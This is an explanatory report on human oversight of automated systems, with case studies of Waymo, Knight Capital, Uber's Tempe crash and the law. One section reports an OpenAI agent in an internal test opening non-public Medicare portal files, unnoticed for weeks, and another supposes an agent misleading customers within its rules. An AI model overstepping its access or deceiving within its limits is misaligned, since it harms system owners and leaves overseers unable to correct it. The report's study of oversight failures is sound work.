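| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and later meets a stopped Waymo car |
| 5:28 pm | Emergency staff first call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service; emergency staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

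Each agent saw one car and its request. Only someone looking at all the requests together could have seen their common cause. Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights, and can now mark an area as having a power outage so that cars there send requests less often.

More agents might not have been enough. Waymo's cars crossed over 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a 30-second answer and all had happened within three hours, answering them would have kept about 19 agents busy on average. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide. Either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or the requests came in bursts, or the traffic jams produced many other requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure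 in the cars.

The jams also created work that agents could not do one car at a time. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who helps one car may achieve nothing until a colleague has moved the car in front of it.

People on the street could see the problem but had little power to fix it. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about three and eight o'clock, the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge in requests had delayed responses to the hotline as well as to cars. The emergency channel failed at the same time as the ordinary one, when the city most needed it.

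An automatic limit that acted early could have made a large difference. Waymo took about 55 minutes from the start of the surge to suspend its service, and most of the complaints came after the suspension, because cars that stop taking passengers still have to get off the road. If Waymo had stopped sending out cars as soon as waiting times doubled, fewer would have been in the affected area at six o'clock. Waymo also had an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response.

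### Warnings that nobody read

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, made millions of trades by mistake and lost over $460 million. The program that sent its orders to the exchanges ran on eight servers, and a technician had installed new code on only seven of them. The eighth still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so customers' orders that reached the eighth server started it again.

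Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending orders, and in 45 minutes 212 small customer orders led to four million trades.

Knight's computers had produced warnings before the market opened at 9:30. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system began emailing a group of staff at about 8:01 with the error "Power Peg disabled", and had sent 97 such emails by the opening. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.) Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them on arrival. Without the investigators' hindsight, an employee who read one at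 8:01 would have had to recognise the name of a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier to see that it mattered.

Once trading began, Knight's senior staff noticed that something was wrong. Their monitoring screen showed large positions building up in one account, but it didn't show the account's $2 million limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these had built up at a steady pace, they would have passed the limit in about one second.

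The technology staff had the access to intervene, but no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

An automatic stop would have helped. The program could have compared the orders it sent out with the orders that came in, and halted when the two no longer matched. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. A hard stop at $2 million might have interrupted legitimate trading on a busy day, but Knight could have set it at $50 million and still avoided almost all of the loss. Giving each person fewer systems to watch would have helped little, because more people would have been looking at the same uninformative screen.

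The SEC also concluded that a second technician could have found the missed server by checking the installation. Ten months earlier, one of Knight's trading desks had used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send wrong orders.

### A monitor who was not watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division was driving itself when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, who was supervising only this one vehicle, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

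According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second at that point, to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take control.

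The operator had a clear view of the road and full authority to brake, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

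The NTSB describes the Uber operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the test route 73 times with the car driving itself, so she was used to not being needed. But she played a show throughout the trip, which goes well beyond the shifts of attention that researchers have measured in experiments. Uber prohibited phone use and had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Earlier on the same trip, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. If she had done this on other days too, a supervisor who checked a few recordings could have noticed before anyone was hurt.

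About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB criticised this because the second person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the first of her responsibilities. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment gives some reason to doubt that a second person would have helped spot hazards, since two-person crews missed as many unannounced events as people working alone. Keeping the operator to her responsibilities seems more likely to have mattered here, because few people would watch television at the wheel with a colleague beside them.

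The evidence for an automatic limit is stronger. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movements. The braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent test with a dummy also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

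Uber later changed the radar frequency, left Volvo's braking system on and brought back the second operator. It also installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds, which had previously triggered no alert.

### Discovery weeks after the event

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending in an internal test opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

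Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next using emails and messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The dates are Australian.

| Date | Event | Days since the agent opened the files |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
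| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin to check whether the report is valid | 87 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies know | 92 |

The first and longest delay occurred because nobody at OpenAI noticed the incident as it happened. Staff found it later in a review of billions of agent runs. A person who spent one minute on each run would need about 9,000 working years to read a billion of them, so no realistic reduction in each supervisor's span would have prevented the delay. An automatic alert could have prevented it if it had identified the agent's access as unauthorised. The government's own systems also failed to detect the access, and the prime minister said the investigation would examine why.

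People caused the second delay. OpenAI knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts better first and had since learned to report with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Reporting too early may raise a false alarm, but waiting leaves the system's owner unable to protect it. A rule requiring notice within three days of recording the incident would have moved the email up by nearly four weeks.

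OpenAI then sent its email to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the prime minister objected to this as well as to the delay. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and found the message about 36 hours after it arrived. As with the emails at Knight, a correct warning reached people in a form that didn't look urgent. Direct contact with the national cybersecurity office might have saved more than a week, though by then 83 days had passed.

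OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any time and Services Australia could have closed the portal. Both had the authority to intervene but lacked information. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

### People who stepped in

People sometimes limited the harm. During the San Francisco power cut, firefighters at the substation moved the Waymo car by hand so that other crews could get through. They could see the obstacle, had time to act and could physically reach the car. The city found at least four incidents that day in which emergency workers moved a car, while Waymo knew of two. The city believes the true number is much higher because its staff were busy responding to the emergency instead of recording incidents. Moving the cars also took firefighters away from their normal duties.

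On 8 June 2025, after the five hotline calls failed, Waymo acted on a text message from the mayor, who had no more information than the dispatchers. A city can't rely on its mayor to clear every blocked street, so the episode is better evidence that the hotline lacked authority within Waymo than that the arrangement worked.

Remote supervision can work well after an accident even when it is too slow to prevent one. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, who suffered minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The agent could not have prevented the collision, which was over before anyone could have answered a call.

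Successful interventions seldom leave such a clear record. When a software maintainer rejects a harmful change from an agent, the closed pull request looks like any other rejected one. Nobody opens an investigation, and the maintainer may not know how much damage the change would have done. An accounts clerk who stops a fraudulent payment may record only "wrong bank details".

Some failures are also more likely to be discovered than others. The Austin school bus had cameras that film drivers who pass it illegally, so they recorded the car's mistake. A wrong answer about a closed lane would probably leave no record outside Waymo. In San Francisco, the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, while Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Many of those stops were harmless, and some had nothing to do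 with dark traffic lights, but the gap shows that much can happen without anyone complaining.

Case reports can show how supervision fails but not how often. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many questions about school buses its agents answer correctly, so one wrong answer is consistent with an error rate of one in a hundred or one in a million. A collection of accident reports also can't show whether supervisors prevent more harm than they cause, because it includes the Austin agent who set a stationary car moving but omits colleagues who gave the right answer.

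Companies could fill part of this gap by recording each time a supervisor stops or corrects a process, and what would probably have happened otherwise. Those judgements would be uncertain, and staff might exaggerate the disasters they averted. Planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, give a more reliable estimate of the share of mistakes that people catch.

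## Where human oversight remains necessary

An organisation may keep a person in an automated process to catch errors, to handle cases nobody foresaw, to choose between contested values, or to answer for the outcome. It often gives all four jobs to the person who gives final approval. But someone who can spot a wrong figure is rarely the right person to decide how strict a rule should be, and may have no power to switch the process off.

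### Four reasons for keeping a person

Suppose a city's housing office uses a program that reads claims for rent support, works out who qualifies and sends refusals. A clerk can catch the program's errors if she compares its figures with the claimant's payslips before the refusal goes out. An automatic comparison with tax records might catch them as well as she does, so this reason for keeping a person weakens as automatic checks improve.

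Some errors show up only across many cases. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) illustrate this in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* with invented records from an AI agent that manages loans. They planted a bias in the records to show that their test could find it. The agent guesses each customer's sex from the name and, at the same level of risk, proposes a freeze or another adverse action about six percentage points more often for customers it classifies as women. In their example, one person reviews about 300 proposals a day, and each may look reasonable, so finding the bias takes an analyst who can compare thousands of records.

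Unforeseen cases need someone with more experience and discretion. A woman who has fled a violent partner may have no payslips or tenancy agreement, and the housing program's rules may not allow for that. A senior caseworker can listen to her, accept other evidence and grant the claim, but only if the case reaches him. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says it is a common mistake to assume that a system will hand over atypical cases, because a system without an explicit mechanism for this may simply carry on. The housing program could alert staff when tax records contradict a claimant's declared income, but it would still miss unusual claims that look ordinary, so claimants also need a way to reach the caseworker.

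The caseworker must be able to change the result as well as stop it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to classify arrangements by how much a person's answers can alter what a system does. For example, a route planner might let a driver accept or reject a single route, choose from several, or work out the journey with it step by step. The paper calls an arrangement "trivial monitoring" if the person can only let the process continue or stop it. That may be enough to catch an error, but a caseworker at the housing office who can only stop a refusal leaves the claimant waiting for the rent.

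When values are contested, people need to decide how to weigh them before the program runs. A strict setting might wrongly refuse 50 eligible families a year, while a lenient one might wrongly pay 200 ineligible ones. Better checking could reduce both numbers, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh an eviction against misspent public money. Elected councillors can make that choice with some legitimacy, ideally after hearing from claimants, and revisit it when they see the results. If clerks made it case by case, a claimant's chances would depend on which clerk handled the claim.

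Only someone with authority over the whole arrangement can answer for the outcome. The head of the housing office can change the program, stop using it or hire more caseworkers. Darapaneni and colleagues apply a condition that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed for autonomous weapons. It requires that what a system does can be traced to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The loan reviewer has 96 seconds for each of her 300 proposals and can't change how the agent works, so putting her name on the file does not meet the condition.

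### Five tests

Five questions help determine where a human check belongs. Is the action reversible? Does a reliable automatic check exist? Is there time to intervene? Does the case resemble those used to test the process? Does the action affect someone's rights?

A person can check a sample of actions afterwards if the actions are easy to undo and undoing them restores what people lost. A housing office can pay a wrongly refused claim six months late, but the tenant may have lost the flat by then.

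An automatic check counts as reliable only if somebody has measured how many of the relevant errors it catches. A program can verify almost perfectly that an invoice adds up, but may not be able to confirm that a supplier's new bank account belongs to the supplier.

When a person has too little time to intervene, designers have to build the safeguard into the process. People can set its limits beforehand and examine the results afterwards, but they can't prevent a particular error as it happens.

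Test results apply only to cases like those tested. A program that handled 99% of last year's claims correctly may do badly after a factory closes and a different group of people starts applying. The office should check the program's decisions more closely then, even if it has seen few errors for years.

When an automated process affects people's rights, a low average error rate is not enough. A firm can accept occasional mistakes in its own invoices because it gains from the speed and bears the loss, but a family that the process wrongly refuses gets none of the savings. The EDPS points out that errors in cases outside a sample may go unnoticed, leaving the people affected with no immediate way to get them corrected. Sampling can show how well the process works overall, but each person it refuses still needs a way to get their own case examined.

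The table gives typical answers for four processes. A particular organisation's answers may differ.

| Process | Can anyone undo it? | Reliable automatic check? | Time to intervene? | Like the cases tested? | Affects rights? | Where the check belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | Yes, until payment | For amounts and quantities | Days | Mostly | Rarely | On mismatches and changed bank details, before payment |
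| Code merging | Usually, but not leaked data | For behaviour that tests cover | Hours or days | Less so for new features | Sometimes | On the plan, and before merging risky changes |
| Benefit refusal | The payment, but often not its effects | For some facts, not for hardship | Days | Not for unusual circumstances | Yes | Before every refusal, and again on appeal |
| Medication dosing | Often not | For maximum doses | Minutes or hours for a prescription, little for a pump | Varies by patient | Yes | On the prescription and the pump's limits, before the first dose |

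Staff can check every refusal without checking every claim. Suppose the housing office receives 1,000 claims a week and the program would refuse 200. At 20 minutes each, checking the refusals would take 67 hours a week, which is full-time work for about two caseworkers. Checking all 1,000 claims would take 333 hours and about nine caseworkers. The program can grant the other 800 claims at once and staff can check a sample later, because a wrong grant costs public money but doesn't put anyone out of their home.

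Organisations can reduce the need for human review by making changes easier to undo. For example, a software team can release a change to 1% of its customers first and withdraw it if faults increase. It can then reserve human review for changes whose harm it couldn't reverse, such as those that delete or expose customers' data.

The right human check on dosing depends on how often the dose changes. A pharmacist can examine a hospital prescription before a nurse gives the first dose. Some automated insulin pumps adjust the dose every five minutes, too often for anyone to approve each change. A clinician instead chooses the settings, the pump stays within its limits and sounds an alarm, and the patient and clinic review the record later. A new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire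 You in California Without a Human* (2026). The law's meaning is much clearer for prescriptions than for a pump's automatic adjustments.

### Lifts and traffic signals

Lifts once had attendants who closed the doors, brought the car level with the floor and prevented overcrowding. Push-button lifts existed by the 1890s, but many large buildings kept their attendants for another half-century or more.

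Engineers had to automate each of the lift attendant's tasks before lifts could run without attendants. Interlocks kept the car from moving with its doors open, and automatic levelling brought it to the floor. If the car went down too fast, a mechanical brake gripped the rails before an attendant could have reacted. A lift also travels in a closed shaft, where its designers have considered most of what can happen, and it can usually just stop when something goes wrong. Stuck passengers can press an alarm button to talk to a person, who may answer calls from thousands of lifts.

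British law still generally requires a competent person to thoroughly examine a passenger lift at a workplace at least every six months. That interval suits parts that wear slowly, but it is too long for a fault that could kill someone on the next journey, so the brake and interlocks have to work without an inspector present.

In Cleveland, Ohio, in 1914, a police officer in a booth switched an early electric traffic signal by hand, and its wiring prevented him from showing green in both directions at once. Timers later took over the switching. Modern American signals have a separate monitor that switches them to flashing if it detects conflicting greens. Drivers provide another safeguard, because they can see the cross traffic and are supposed to treat a dark signal as a stop sign. Technicians still inspect and repair the equipment, and police officers still direct traffic after crashes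 and during power cuts.

Engineers also still decide how to divide signal time between pedestrians and drivers. A sensor can measure how fast people walk, but somebody has to decide how many slow walkers it is acceptable to leave in the road when the light changes. In 2009 the US federal manual lowered the walking speed that engineers should normally assume when timing crossings from 4 feet per second to 3.5. On a street 60 feet wide, this gives people about 17 seconds to cross instead of 15, and makes drivers wait about two seconds longer.

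Like a lift, a payment program takes few kinds of action and can usually stop safely, in its case by holding the payment. The housing program is much less like a lift, because its designers can't list all the ways claimants' circumstances vary, and stopping it harms claimants whose rent is due.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Darapaneni and colleagues quote the Act's requirement that overseers also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and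 support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows some exceptions for police and border authorities.

EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields, including decisions on public benefits and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The housing program would therefore come under Article 14 in 2027, and many dosing systems in 2028. Invoice matching and code merging would usually fall outside it. Even in a listed field, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task,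 unless they profile people. A city that divided its claims program into small pieces might try to argue that some of them were exempt.

Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight suits AI agents poorly, because agents are meant to work largely on their own. They note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

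An organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of an automated process. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that a lender relied on heavily. A loan officer who always follows the score therefore doesn't make the process a human one. Chiodo and colleagues argue that Articles 14 and 22 still oversimplify the person's role, because two arrangements can both count as human involvement yet differ greatly in safety.

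California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that a human reviewed the decision and whom to contact about it.

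PYMNTS reported that a manager must support an AI-driven dismissal with other evidence, such as performance reviews. The text is less strict because it also lets the manager use the data behind the system's output. If a faulty badge reader missed a warehouse worker's arrivals, a manager could check her attendance score against the badge records and find that they agreed.

National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law does not define "primarily". But once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for such a decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $120 of a manager's time, an employer considering only this penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless the state penalised at least 24% of violations. Public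 prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, so the financial risk is higher. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators dropped a provision letting workers sue for damages and replaced a right to a copy of 12 months of one's own data with a right to a description of the data used. The second change makes it harder for employees to find errors themselves.

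None of the three laws limits how much one person may supervise. The rule on biometric matches requires a minimum number of people to check each match, but doesn't cap how many matches a person may check. A court might decide that someone with 96 seconds per case had not overseen the system effectively, but employers have no published standard for how much time is enough. Lawmakers could fix a minimum time per case, though the right figure would vary widely between processes. They could instead require organisations to publish how many cases each reviewer handles and how many planted errors they catch.

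### The dispute over oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to people who were never able to correct the systems. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal.

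Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used a computer program to compare the income that welfare recipients had declared with their tax records. The program often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, the program would treat her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year and could demand repayment. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. More careful staff could have helped individual claimants, but only senior officials and ministers could have ended the averaging.

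Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the promise of human review. A case from 2020 at least shows how little power an oversight body may have. The exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Protests by students, who had no formal role in overseeing the algorithm, led the government to abandon the results within days.

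The EDPS agrees with Green that adding a person doesn't excuse a defective system, but it thinks oversight can work under the right conditions. Following research by Sterz and colleagues (2024), it says the person needs a way to intervene, relevant information, real authority to override the system and intentions that fit the role. It also asks organisations to allow enough time for review.

Between 2014 and 2019, advisers at Polish job centres could override a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. But the advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, so the power to correct the program often had little practical effect.

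There is less evidence that meeting the conditions is enough. Experienced radiologists had the expertise to reject wrong suggestions and still followed many of them. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, so more information can make people worse at catching errors. In another study, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending could override an AI system, but they were no more inclined to follow one designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests first, and many weren't trying to make the outcome fairer.

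Testing whether reviewers have enough time and good enough information is more useful before a failure, because it is easy to say afterwards that they needed more. An organisation could plant errors and compare how many a reviewer catches with 96 seconds per case and with ten minutes. The rate at which reviewers agree with a system is a poor substitute for such a test. An audit found that Spanish police followed the ratings of VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Neither that figure nor the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's commands is by itself proof of carelessness.

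Planted errors would supply the kind of evidence Green asks for, so he and the EDPS are closer than they first appear. They differ more when such evidence is missing, because Green would not let the agency adopt the algorithm, while the EDPS mainly recommends ways to improve the oversight.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) address the problem that AI agents act too fast and too often for the people legally responsible for them to keep up. They propose that the responsible person write rules in advance and that separate software apply them to every action before the agent carries it out. The software would refer an action to the person only when the rules called for human judgement. They compare the responsible person to someone who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares and is fairly held responsible for a trade within those limits.

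The evidence favours built-in limits where somebody can say precisely what the process must not do. A cap on Knight Capital's positions could have stopped its losses within seconds, and Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a rule doesn't restrict anything its author forgot to include. An agent could keep to its spending limit and deal only with approved customers while misleading them about prices. Robodebt shows that software can also apply a bad rule consistently to many people.

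Built-in limits don't remove the need for attentive people either, because somebody still has to decide the cases the software refers. Under the proposal, the software would record each approval against a named person, and could narrow an agent's permissions if the agent sent too many requests. Blycha and colleagues accept that this doesn't determine how carefully the person reviews each request. Nobody has yet tested the full system, but the team plans simulations to measure how much it would help. Such a limit would suit the payment program well, but it couldn't detect a claimant's hardship if the rules didn't cover their circumstances.

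### Who answers for the outcome

An organisation stays responsible for work that a reviewer has approved. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the organisation has to provide oversight as a control, and that it remains accountable for personal data under the GDPR. They would treat a reviewer's reflexive approvals as evidence that the organisation had designed its oversight badly. They add that no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

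The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system she had little power to control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. The legal aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault for looking at her phone, but Uber made the decisions about braking and staffing.

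Companies have had less success blaming the software. Blycha and colleagues note that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also describe a lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, in which California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. These claims, on which no court has ruled, concern the company's own decisions about supervision rather than one employee's failure to step in.

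Before anything goes wrong, an organisation can record who can switch each process off, who can change its rules and whom an affected person can contact. At the housing office, the clerk may be the right contact for a wrong figure, but the head of the office should be responsible for the program.
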